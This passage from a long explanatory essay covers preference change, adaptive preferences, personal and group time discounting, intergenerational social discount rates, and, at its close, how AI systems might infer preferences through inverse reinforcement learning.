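He has made a related proposal elsewhere for conflicts over time, based on respect for a person's autonomy at each stage of life. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, objects that this proposal can't explain why Bricker's old man is worse off for regretting his youth. Under the proposal, the regret doesn't count because the young man didn't share it.

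### Changing people to fit the world

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that there are two ways to satisfy a preference. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we can give her an apple or make her want the banana. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, we have no reason to favour one over the other.

Sometimes it is kinder to change a person's preference. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents might reasonably interest her in painting or punk music instead. Bricker goes further and holds that a prudent person will, where possible, come to want what they are going to get.

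But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and replaces it with an intense desire for whatever is already the case, down to the number of fish in the Amazon. If satisfaction is all that matters, everyone should be plugged into this machine. People may strongly prefer that nobody tamper with their desires, but the machine can remove that preference first.

The town could do something similar without a machine. Suppose it can run a publicity campaign that leaves each resident at +5 for whatever it has decided. Later satisfaction then adds up to 15 whether the town opens the casino or leaves the lot empty, so the town can't use the sum to choose between them. Whoever runs the campaign can count on unanimous approval either way.

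Zinke considers a rule that would prevent this: satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only if they can't be satisfied. The rule is sensible, but Zinke doubts that preference utilitarianism can justify it. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, which appeals to autonomy rather than to satisfying preferences.

People's later approval doesn't provide the missing justification. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, which he firmly opposes. He comes to love the child and is glad of what the government did when he learns of it. *Persons, Person Stages, Adaptive Preferences, and Historical Wrongs* (2023) describes a case in which Lucifer breaks Xavier's back. Xavier later founds a school that becomes the centre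 of his life, and Lucifer claims to need no excuse because the school wouldn't exist without the attack. Xavier may sincerely prefer the life he has, but it doesn't follow that Lucifer did nothing wrong, and a town that consulted only Xavier's present preferences couldn't recognize that wrong.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People also adjust their desires without anyone manipulating them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is available. Sen has long argued that people living with lasting poverty or subordination may learn to want very little, so measuring how well their desires are satisfied hides how badly off they are.

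Adding up preferences works against people who have learned to want less because they expect less. Imagine a council that can pay either for a girl's schooling or for better parking outside a rich man's house. She has grown up expecting no education and wants it with strength 1, while he wants the parking with strength 3. If the council goes by the sum, it will pay for the parking, even if she would have wanted school with strength 10 had anyone ever suggested she might go.

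The council could use the 10 instead, but it can't simply undo every adaptation. Someone who becomes seriously ill may stop caring about a career and start caring more about friends, and Pettigrew suggests that illness can let people see features of society they had missed. That person might resent an official who restored the old ambitions. Elster's distinction helps a little, since the fox didn't choose to dislike grapes. But plenty of good preferences form unconsciously, and a person might deliberately train herself to expect nothing from a cruel husband. Surely the girl's case is troubling because she ought to have had the chance to go to school, which is a judgement about what people are owed.

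### Is the later person the same person?

In one of Parfit's best-known cases, a young Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke it.

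If only present preferences count, the nobleman was right to sign the document when he was young and is right to want to revoke it in middle age. Concurrentism favours the older man because he is the one who will keep or lose the land. His wife may think he is still the man she made the promise to and can release her from it. Or she may think, as he once asked her to, that he is no longer that man and has no right to release her. She could know everything he wanted at both ages and still not know which view to take.

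Philosophers disagree about this too. *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses whether those who see a person as a series of stages can explain the principle that each stage has reason to promote the well-being of the others. One could reject this principle and treat the stages as separate people, but Harsanyi's symmetry requires equal weight for each person. If today's Ana and the Ana of ten years from now count as two people because their values differ, then Ana gets two votes on the casino and Ben, who never changes his mind, gets one.

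## Is it a mistake to care less about one's own future?

Ben never changes his mind about the casino, but he may still care less about next year than about tomorrow. Economists call this discounting. If the town counts its residents' futures, it has to decide whether to discount those futures as the residents do. That depends partly on whether discounting is a mistake.

### Two ways to discount

The standard model is exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. It gives a benefit t periods away a weight of δᵗ, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes in a year, 81 in two years and about 35 in ten. Economists often use a discount rate ρ instead, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.9 is a rate of about 11% a year.

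People who discount exponentially never drop a plan merely because time has passed. Suppose Ben compares a benefit A at time t with a larger benefit B s periods later. He is comparing Aδᵗ with Bδᵗ⁺ˢ, and dividing both by δᵗ leaves A and Bδˢ. His choice doesn't depend on t, so if he prefers B a year ahead, he will still prefer it when A becomes available.

Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula instead. The most familiar version, according to *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012), divides a benefit's amount by (1 + k × delay) to get its present value, so a higher k means more impatience. If k is 0.1 per day and Ben can have 50 now or 60 in five days, the 60 is worth 60/1.5 = 40 to him, so he takes the 50. If both are thirty days further off, the 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 60 is worth 60/4.5 = 13.3, so he plans to wait for the 60. Fifteen days before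 the 50 is due, both are worth 20, and after that he prefers the 50.

Economists use a simpler version that gives the present a weight of 1, the next period βδ, the one after βδ², and so on. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, call β the present-bias parameter and δ the long-run discount factor. Suppose β is 0.75 and δ is 1, and that for Ana the effort of a run counts as −8 on the day and the later health benefit as +10. Running today scores 0.75 × 10 − 8 = −0.5, so she stays at home. Running tomorrow scores 0.75 × (10 − 8) = +1.5, so she plans to go then, but the next day the same calculation leads her to put it off again.

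### What measurement finds

*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) tabulated 42 studies that estimated people's discount rates. The estimates ranged from −6% a year to infinity and did not converge over time.

How steeply people appear to discount their future depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one study, people asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today gave a median answer of $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When the question was what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, or about 2% a year.

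People show high discount rates in real financial decisions as well as on questionnaires. When the American armed forces were shrinking, they offered more than 60,000 people either a lump sum or yearly payments. One grade of servicemen, for example, could have $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The yearly payments were generally the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below 17.5%, and the interest rate at the time was 7%. More than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

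But people can prefer money now without caring less about their future. They may expect inflation, expect to be richer later, or doubt that the payment will arrive. In a Dutch experiment, 82% of people preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 in a month. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, 39% preferred the earlier one, perhaps because it no longer had the advantage of being certain. Frederick and colleagues suspect that if researchers could control for all such influences, many choices would imply much lower discount rates, possibly zero.

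Later reviews have pooled the estimates and corrected for selective publication. *Individual Discount Rates* reports a mean discount rate of 33% a year across experiments, and finds that people tend to be less patient about health than about money. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies of β and δ. It puts β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, so present bias seems slight for money and considerable for other rewards.

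These differences are large enough to decide the casino dispute. With corrected preferences, the casino opens only if the town gives the later total less than a fifth of the weight of the present one. Over ten years, that corresponds to a discount rate above about 17.5% a year. At 33% the later total gets a weight of 0.06 and the casino opens, while at 2% it gets about 0.8 and the lot stays empty. (This assumes that all the residents share one rate.)

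### Do people really reverse their plans?

When the Dutch researchers asked about the same two sums 26 weeks further off, only 37% preferred the smaller one. Everyone answered at a single time, so nobody had changed their mind, although the result looks like the reversal that the hyperbolic formula predicts. Read and colleagues give the example of a boy whose girlfriend's birthday is in three weeks. He might sensibly prefer $100 now to $110 in 4 weeks, and also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks. The birthday will be long past by then, so he will still want the $110.

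To find real reversals, researchers have to ask the same people twice, as Read and colleagues did in two experiments. In the first, 128 people chose every Tuesday for four weeks between pairs of payments such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, they had an unexpected chance to choose again, and anyone who chose the $20 certificate would get it within the hour.

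| Study | Participants | Switches to the sooner payment | Switches to the later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel, 1983 | 23 patients in a drug programme | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Onculer, 2009 | 38 business students | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 201 | 19 | 20 |

Some people made more than one pair of choices. Read and colleagues suspect that participants in the two earlier studies influenced one another, with the patients wanting cash for the weekend and the business students favouring the larger sum. In their own experiments, each person chose alone, and impatient switches were no more common than patient ones.

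Read and colleagues accept that people break resolutions, but they think arousal may explain many of the cases that others put down to discounting, such as the workers in Amsterdam who ordered fruit and then took chocolate. Other people may have changed their minds because of new information. One participant switched to the earlier certificate after remembering that her husband's birthday was coming up. They also dispute the usual account of the childbirth study. Loewenstein had reported that even experienced mothers changed their minds about anaesthesia, but according to Read and colleagues, nearly all the women who did so were giving birth for the first time.

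### No discounting at all

None of this shows which rate people ought to use. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He accepted that people may prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now might matter more than this one if they will be better able to enjoy it. But he thought a difference in time alone was no reason to care more about one moment than another.

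This view is now called temporal neutrality. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, discusses a case of Parfit's that makes it harder to accept. You wake up in hospital with amnesia, and a nurse tells you that either you had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or you will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would rather have had the long one, although their lives would then contain more pain. If neutrality is correct, this preference is a mistake too. Dougherty agrees that it is a mistake, but grants that some people will be more confident that the preference is reasonable than in any argument against it.

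Sidgwick saw that someone could also question the principle itself. If a utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my happiness for somebody else's, he wrote, one may equally ask why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. The question is especially awkward for anyone who thinks, as Hume did, that a person is only a series of feelings. Sidgwick didn't press it, because common sense doesn't require reasons for looking after oneself. He regarded neutrality as self-evident and didn't try to derive it from people's preferences, which may not be neutral.

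### Any rate, as long as it is constant

Callender (2022) explains in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that philosophers commonly dismiss discounting the future as irrational, while economists accept it if it is exponential. Samuelson, who proposed the exponential formula, denied that it had anything to do with welfare. It became a standard of rationality after the economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that only exponential discounters will keep to their plans whenever they reconsider them.

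The usual objection to discounting the future at a rate that isn't constant is that other people can exploit those who do it. Suppose Ben discounts hyperbolically and is due to receive 50 in thirty days. A trader offers to replace it with 60 in thirty-five days for a small fee, and Ben accepts. On the thirtieth day, the trader offers him 50 immediately in exchange for the later 60 and another small fee, and he accepts again. He ends up with the 50 he was due at the start, less two fees.

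This argument puts no limit on how steeply people may discount. Someone who halves the value of happiness for each year of delay would give up 1,000 units in ten years for one unit today, since 1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.98. No trader could exploit this person by the same method, because the preference never reverses. Callender remarks in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that an exponential discounter may be "plotting paths to sure ruin".

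### Siding with the long-run self

Ana keeps planning to run and never goes. Many behavioural economists would judge what is good for her by δ alone and treat β as an error. By that standard, the run is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and she should go.

One reason to side with Ana's long-run self is that it seems to have a majority. Every day before Friday, she wants to run on Friday, and she prefers to stay at home only when Friday comes. But counting selves is itself an aggregation rule, and Friday's Ana could reply that she is the one who has to do the running. Bernheim and Rangel's point about choices made from a distance also applies here, since having more of these choices doesn't make distance a better guide.

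Ericson and Laibson list the right standard of welfare as an open question. They call preferences "present-focused" rather than using the usual term, "present-biased", because "biased" implies a mistake. They point out that choices favoring the present needn't come from inconsistent preferences. A man may leave ice cream off his shopping list but eat it whenever it is in front of him because resisting it is unpleasant. If he wanted to act this way all along, there is no conflict between his earlier and later preferences for an economist to resolve.

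The long-run self may not be patient either. If Ana's δ were 0.7 and the health benefit came one period after the run, her long-run self would value the run at 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, so judging her by δ would favor staying at home.

### Must discounting be exponential?

Callender doubts that rationality requires exponential discounting. He distinguishes three conditions. Stationarity means that adding the same delay to two options doesn't change which one a person prefers today. Consistency means that the preference between two dated options stays the same as the dates approach. Invariance means that a person choosing next year would make the same choice as now if the options were the same distance away. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

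Anyone who discounts hyperbolically violates stationarity, but could still satisfy consistency by violating invariance. Suppose Cai's employer offers 100 now or 125 in a month. The firm is equally likely to be sound and certain to pay, or unsound with a 50% chance of failing each month. It has a 75% chance of lasting a month, so the later payment is worth 125 × 0.75 = 93.75 and Cai takes the 100. Now suppose the offer is 100 in two months or 125 in three. The firm has a 62.5% chance of lasting two months and a 56.25% chance of lasting three, so the payments are worth 62.5 and about 70.3, and Cai plans to wait for the 125.

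Cai will also keep to this plan. A firm that has lasted two months is probably sound, and its chance of lasting another month is 0.9. The expected value of the 125 is then 112.5, which is still more than 100. Cai's effective discount rate is lower for rewards further in the future, but Cai has not reversed any plan, so a trader has nothing to exploit. Callender reports that in a study in rural Nigeria that tested all three conditions, more people violated invariance than violated either of the other two.

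A defender of exponential discounting can reply that Cai is discounting for risk, not time. Callender accepts that the two are logically separate, but thinks people can hardly separate them in practice, because everyone ages and dies. He compares "pure" time preferences with the wishes of an ideal observer so unlike us that we needn't follow them. He also doubts that people are irrational for being exploitable if they are unlikely to meet an exploiter. Finally, he argues that people's values change, so they needn't always honour old plans.

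This is a good reason not to call people irrational because of their answers to a questionnaire, but a weaker reason to think it is rational to care less about a future pleasure just because it is later. Sidgwick allowed for uncertainty, and we can still ask whether Cai should prefer a pleasure today to a slightly greater one next year if both are certain and Cai will be equally able to enjoy them.

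### Caring less about someone you hardly know

Pettigrew took from Parfit the idea that people are more closely connected to some of their selves than to others. This idea also offers a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on risk. In Parfit's argument, as Bartels and Rips explain it in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, these connections usually weaken over time. Nobody has to care as much about most other people as about themselves. So if my later self will be very different from me, perhaps I don't have to care as much about him either.

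People do seem to reason somewhat like this. In two of Bartels and Rips's five studies, people who expected to stay more like their present selves discounted later benefits less. In the other three, participants chose for fictional characters about to undergo a major change, such as a religious conversion, and preferred them to receive benefits before the change and burdens after it. An earlier study by Frederick found almost no link between discounting and how similar people expected their later selves to be.

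Even if the argument is sound, it wouldn't justify exponential discounting. A conversion next spring might weaken the connection more than the following twenty years do, so the weights would fall suddenly instead of at a constant rate. The argument also concerns only what one person may do for herself. Ana may be free to favour her present self over a distant one, as she may favour herself over a stranger. But the town's sum gives strangers equal weight, so the council shouldn't count the Ana of ten years from now for less just because she may be like a stranger to today's Ana.

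### Two ways to become consistent

Suppose Ben learns about the trader and wants to stop reversing his plans. He could adopt a constant discount factor above about 0.964 a day and wait for the 60 however near the 50 was, or adopt one below that and take the 50 however far off it was. Either would make him consistent and protect him from the trader. But he would prefer the higher factor a month ahead and the lower one on the day, so his choice between them depends on when he is asked.

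We therefore can't choose between a patient self and an impatient one on consistency alone. We could choose using Sidgwick's principle, or a rule that people's plans deserve more respect than their impulses, but each needs its own defence. When Ben is deciding only about his own money, that defence might appeal to prudence rather than morality. The question becomes moral when the council uses a discount rate to decide how much Ana's sleepless nights ten years from now count against what Cai wants today.

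## How should a group discount the future when its members disagree and some are not yet born?

If the council wants to discount the future as its residents do, it has to combine their different rates. Averaging them can make the group inconsistent even when all its members are consistent.

Suppose Jo and Kit share a garden and get equal enjoyment from it. Each discounts exponentially, Jo with a factor of 0.5 a year and Kit with a factor of 0.9. They decide together by averaging their discounted scores. If they can have a benefit of 10 now or one of 14 next year, the 14 is worth 7 to Jo and 12.6 to Kit, an average of 9.8, so they take the 10. If they are choosing between 10 in year five and 14 in year six, the averages are 3.11 and 3.83, so they plan to wait. But when year five arrives and they average again, the averages are 10 and 9.8, so they take the 10.

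Neither Jo nor Kit has changed their mind. Jo would always take the 10, and Kit would always wait for the 14. But seen from today, year five has a weight of only 0.03 for Jo and 0.59 for Kit, so Kit's preference dominates the plan. When year five arrives, Jo gives it full weight, and the group chooses the 10.

### Why a different average doesn't help

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that any group whose members all have different discount factors can meet two conditions only by adopting one member's preferences and ignoring everyone else's. The first condition is that the group must prefer one plan to another if all its members do. The second is that its ranking of two plans must not change if both start a year later, and must not depend on years in which the plans are identical. They assume that each person discounts at a constant rate, that everyone experiences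 the same stream of benefits, and that a smooth utility function can represent the group's ranking.

Zuber (2011) showed in *The aggregation of preferences* that if a social ranking respects unanimity, ignores the past and is consistent over time, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Each person's utility must also be a sum over time. Even then, delaying two options equally can change their ranking unless everyone has the same constant discount rate.

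Jo and Kit could use a single factor of 0.7, halfway between their own. They would then never reverse a plan, but they would sometimes reject a change that both of them want. Suppose a change would bring them 48 more now, 140 less next year and 100 more the year after. Jo values it at 48 − 70 + 25 = +3, and Kit at 48 − 126 + 81 = +3. With a factor of 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so they would reject it. Jackson and Yariv's proof uses changes of this kind, which move benefits from the middle of a period to both ends.

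Voting causes a different problem. In an example of theirs, three people consider changing a plan that covers three years. The table shows how each person values the changes:

| | No change | +1, −6, +6 | +2, −6, +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about this year | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Has a discount factor of 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Doesn't discount | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Two of the three people prefer the first change to no change, two prefer the second change to the first, and two prefer no change to the second. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the person with the middle discount factor does not settle the matter.

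### Choosing for a group in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of a group whose members differ in patience. Sixty people in Los Angeles each made 38 choices between sets of payments to three group members. The researchers assigned the members' discount factors, so nobody's real impatience affected the payments.

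In one choice, two members, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, could both receive either 105 immediately or 160 one period later. After discounting, the sooner option paid them 105 each, and the later one paid them 32 and 144. A second choice delayed both options by one period, so the sooner option paid 21 and 95, and the later one paid 6 and 130. The third member received 80 in every case. Anyone who wanted the highest total would pick the sooner option in the first choice and the later one in the second, and more than a third of the participants did so.

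Over several pairs of choices, 75% of participants showed a present bias and only one was consistent. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

The choosers divided real money between other people in the room, so they had a reason to take the task seriously. But they mostly saw the discounted payments rather than dates, and no one had to wait. The experiment shows that people who balance others' interests tend to produce the pattern the theory predicts, but not that a real committee would abandon its plan when the time came.

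### Keeping the plan by changing the weights

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, make this criticism of the experiment and also dispute what the theorem shows. Like Callender, they separate consistency (sticking to a plan) from invariance (using the same rule at every date). Jackson and Yariv's result implicitly requires both. A group that gives up invariance can stick to its plans without a dictator.

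To do so, the group multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Jo and Kit start with 50% each. After five years, Jo's weight is about 5% and Kit's about 95%. The 14 in year six is then worth about 12.3 to the pair, so they wait for it as planned.

Under this rule, Jo loses nearly all influence. Jo and Kit start with equal weights, but by year ten Jo's weight is below 0.3%, even though Jo still uses the garden and cares as much about the present as Kit does.

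Millner and Heal defend such rules with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Over the next ten years, Ada spends hers while Bertha saves. If the planner then returns and again gives the twins equal weight, some of Bertha's savings will go to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already had her share.

That seems right about the twins, but Jo may not have had anything extra. The garden benefits them both, so if they wait for the 14, Jo loses influence without having enjoyed an early reward. It also matters when the weights start to change. The day of the inheritance is a natural starting point for the twins, but a town gets new residents every year and has no obvious first day. If the council restarts the process whenever somebody moves in, the reversals will return.

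Millner and Heal think that shifting weights describe a fixed group better than a succession of different groups. They imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations, where some citizens care more about their descendants than others do. Each generation will probably decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people alive at the time, and has little reason to keep the weights an earlier generation chose.

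### Why the group's rate falls over time

Jo and Kit, as a pair, become more patient the further ahead they look. Their combined discount factor is 0.7 between this year and next, 0.88 between years five and six, and 0.899 between years ten and eleven. Jo's weight on distant years shrinks so much faster than Kit's that the combined factor approaches Kit's 0.9. In any group that averages its members' discount factors this way, the most patient member eventually determines the rate.

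In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), the economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to public policy, using a survey of 2,160 economists whose preferred discount rates ranged from −3% to 27%. He found that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, the spread of opinion makes the effective social rate decline significantly over time.

Suppose the economists are evenly split between 1% and 7%. A benefit of £1 billion in a hundred years is worth about £370 million today at 1% and £1.2 million at 7%. The average of those two values is about £185 million, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. If the government averaged the two rates instead, it would use 4% and value the benefit at only £20 million. So it has to decide whether to average the rates or the values, and averaging the values makes the benefit worth about nine times as much.

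The same arithmetic applies to one person who is unsure which rate is correct. *Weitzman discounting* (Pannell Discussions, 2019) explains that Weitzman showed this uncertainty is equivalent to a known rate that falls over time, and that he recommended the "lowest possible" rate for the far future. This makes sense if the economists are estimating a fact, such as the return on future investments. A government that later revised its plan might have learned more about that fact. But if the economists disagree about how much later generations matter, averaging their answers is a compromise between moral views, and the government would need a reason to consult economists rather than anyone else.

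*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) gives another reason for a declining rate. In one example, two people share a steady income, and one discounts at 20% a year and the other at 5%. They do best if the impatient person consumes more at first and the patient one consumes more later. Moving income between two distant dates then mostly affects the patient person, so the group should discount at close to 5% when deciding whether to do so. In the extreme case where neither minds uneven consumption, the group's rate drops from 20% to 5% after about nine years.

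This argument requires that the members share efficiently and can commit to their plan at the start. It also requires that people mind fluctuations in their consumption less as they get richer.

Britain and France have already adopted declining discount rates as official policy, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer discuss whether the United States should too. If the decline comes from averaging people's impatience, a government that restarts its schedule of rates every year can face Jo and Kit's problem, planning a sacrifice that its successors then don't want to make.

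### Giving later generations a say

The members discussed so far are all alive when the group makes its decision. In a 1963 passage that Baum quotes, the economist Stephen Marglin called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of present members of the body politic. On this view, later generations affect policy only as far as living citizens care about them. This at least makes the task manageable, since a government can ask living citizens what they want.

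The opposing tradition starts from impartiality. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". Parfit asks us to imagine leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a century later. The delay seems to be no reason to give the child's pain less weight.

Ramsey and Marglin could agree about what every living person wants and still disagree about policy, because Marglin's principle is about whom a democratic government represents and Ramsey's is about how much a benefit matters morally. Someone who accepts Ramsey's view could ask living voters to be more generous, or conclude that the government should sometimes overrule them.

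A discount factor also determines how much influence each generation has. Suppose all generations are the same size and each gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The living then have at least a tenth of the total weight, however long humanity lasts. With a factor of 0.99, they have at least a hundredth. With no discounting, their share shrinks as the number of future generations grows, and Baum points out that the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years.

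*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) shows that including later generations can also remove the conflict between unanimity and a constant discount rate. In the model, each person lives for one period, cares about later periods too, and has a child with the same tastes and patience. The planner has to prefer one plan to another only if everyone now alive and in later generations prefers it. If all the living want to ruin the environment, the planner can refuse, because their descendants would object.

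For example, suppose the members of a family give the next period half the weight of their own. If the planner counts only the first generation, the second period gets a weight of 0.5. The second generation gives its own period full weight and doesn't care about the first period, which is over. If the planner counts the second generation with a weight of 0.4, the second period's total weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. With suitable weights for later generations, the planner can use a constant discount factor of 0.9 throughout. A factor of 0.5 would give the second generation no weight.

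When there are many families, how patient the planner must be depends on their tastes. If everyone enjoys the same things equally, the planner need only be more patient than the least patient family, so for Jo's and Kit's families any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. If their tastes differ, the factor must be above 0.9. Suppose Jo's family likes concerts and Kit's likes gardens. To keep the same balance between concerts and gardens in every period, the planner must discount both at the same rate. Counting descendants can only make the planner more patient than the family that enjoys each good, so the shared discount factor must be higher than either family's own.

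Feng and Ke conclude that this can justify a social discount rate close to zero. But their argument sets only a minimum level of patience. Discount factors of 0.91 and 0.99 both satisfy the conditions, although the first gives the living 9% of the total weight and the second 1%. Even a tiny difference in tastes raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9. Feng and Ke also assume that every future person counts, so the result can't persuade someone who agrees with Marglin.

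A planner who counts future people must also decide whether to count parents' wishes for their descendants. Feng and Ke note that some economists would exclude these wishes. A wish about how one's great-grandchildren will live is an external preference, like Ben's objection to other people's gambling, so the dispute between Dworkin and Hart about double counting and undercounting applies to it too.

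### Choices that affect who will exist

Feng and Ke's model has a fixed list of future people, but real policies change who is born. If the casino opens, people will move to the town for work, meet partners there and have children who would not otherwise have existed. After a century or two, perhaps nobody in the town would have been born if the lot had stayed empty.

Policies that affect who will be born raise what philosophers call the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, and as a result people two centuries later have harder lives that are still worth living. Had the country conserved its resources, different people would have been born. So the people who live with the shortage can't complain that the policy made them worse off. Most of us still think there was something wrong with the policy, but we can't explain this just by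 saying that it frustrated the preferences of people who would otherwise have had better lives.

The casino may also shape what later residents want. Suppose that if it opens, the residents a century later will have grown up with it and score it at +3. If it doesn't open, a different set of residents will value the quiet and score a casino at −3. Either way, the later residents will approve of the council's decision. This resembles the publicity campaign that leaves everyone content with the outcome, except that nobody is manipulating anyone and the two populations are different people.

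The council could ask how satisfied each population would be with its own life, much as Bykvist lets each possible self judge only the life it leads. But suppose opening the casino would lead to 1,000 residents with a satisfaction of 6 each, and keeping the lot empty would lead to 500 with a satisfaction of 10 each. The first population has the higher total, 6,000 against 5,000, while the second has the higher average. To choose between them, the council needs a view about whether it is good to create more satisfied people, and it can't get that view from either population's preferences about its own life.

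### What experts recommend

Economists who advise governments usually have to name a number. Many start from a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

social discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the discount on well-being just because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Someone who is completely impartial between generations sets ρ to zero but may still discount money. If g is 2% and η is 1, their discount rate on money is 2%, because £100 will matter less to our richer descendants. Ericson and Laibson point out that Ramsey distinguished between discounting money and discounting utility.

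Disagreement about discount rates greatly affects climate policy. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a central rate of 1.4% and called for strong, immediate action. His critic William Nordhaus preferred a long-term rate of about 4.5%. Preventing £1 billion of damage a hundred years from now is worth about £250 million today at Stern's rate, but only about £12 million at Nordhaus's.

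Drupp et al. (2015) surveyed 197 academics who had published on social discounting. They asked about each part of the formula separately, and for a recommended social discount rate and a range of acceptable rates. In the version published in 2018, which covers more than 200 experts, over three-quarters would accept a rate of 2%. For pure time preference, the median answer was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero.

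Experts can agree on a 2% discount rate without agreeing about ethics. If η is 1, one expert may reach 2% by weighing all generations equally and expecting 2% growth, while another reaches it with a pure time preference of 1% and expected growth of 1%. In 2023 the economist Frikk Nesje and three colleagues reported that economists and philosophers supported similar paths for climate policy, but for different reasons. Such agreement is useful to a government that has to choose a policy soon, though it might not last if growth slowed and the two kinds of reasoning began to lead to different rates.

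The casino scores measure strength of preference rather than money, so the relevant part of the formula is pure time preference. The casino stays shut at a rate of zero or 0.5% a year, but opens if the residents discount their own futures at 33%, the average in experiments. A council that chose the experts' rate over the residents' rate would have to explain that choice to the residents.

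## Can an AI system learn from behaviour which preferences to follow?

The council had everyone's scores, including those for calmer moods and later years, but an AI system usually has to infer what people want from what they do. This might even be an advantage, because with enough records of people choosing when calm, excited, hungry and misinformed, a system could perhaps learn for itself which choices were mistakes. Nobody would then have to decide beforehand which preferences to use.

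### From choices to preferences

Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes much as a utility function does, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It can then help people get what they apparently wanted instead of just copying what they did.

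The simplest version assumes that people always pick the best option, which they don't. Researchers therefore often use the Boltzmann model, in which better options are only more likely:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × its utility)

Here β measures how reliably a person picks what they prefer. (This is unrelated to the present-bias parameter of the same name.) If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they choose the best option more often. Suppose an evening at a casino has a utility of 2 for Ana, an evening at home has a utility of 1, and her β is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the probability that she goes to the casino is 7.4/(7.4 + 2.7), or about 73%.

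A system that watches Ana observes only the 73% and has to infer β and the utilities from it. If β were 0.5 and the utilities 4 and 2, the products would be the same, so the 73% would be too. Ana may therefore care a little and choose carefully, or care twice as much and choose less carefully. This doesn't matter if the system is only helping Ana, but a town that adds up strengths of preference needs to know which is true.

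Suppose both signs are reversed, so that β is −1 and the utilities are −2 and −1. The products are again 2 and 1, and Ana still goes to the casino 73% of the time. On this reading she prefers to stay at home but tends to choose what she likes less. The two readings predict the same behaviour in every choice she could face, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Nobody would believe the second one, and researchers normally exclude it by requiring that β not be negative, but that is an assumption about Ana that doesn't come from her choices.

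### Why simplicity doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is much more general. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, including any biases. It also assumes that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any real system could know. Even then, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

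Scientists face similar problems all the time, since any set of data has endless possible explanations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Here are five explanations of everything Ana does:

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
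|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Excitement, money, sleep and so on | Fairly well, with human biases |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | Always gets what she wants |
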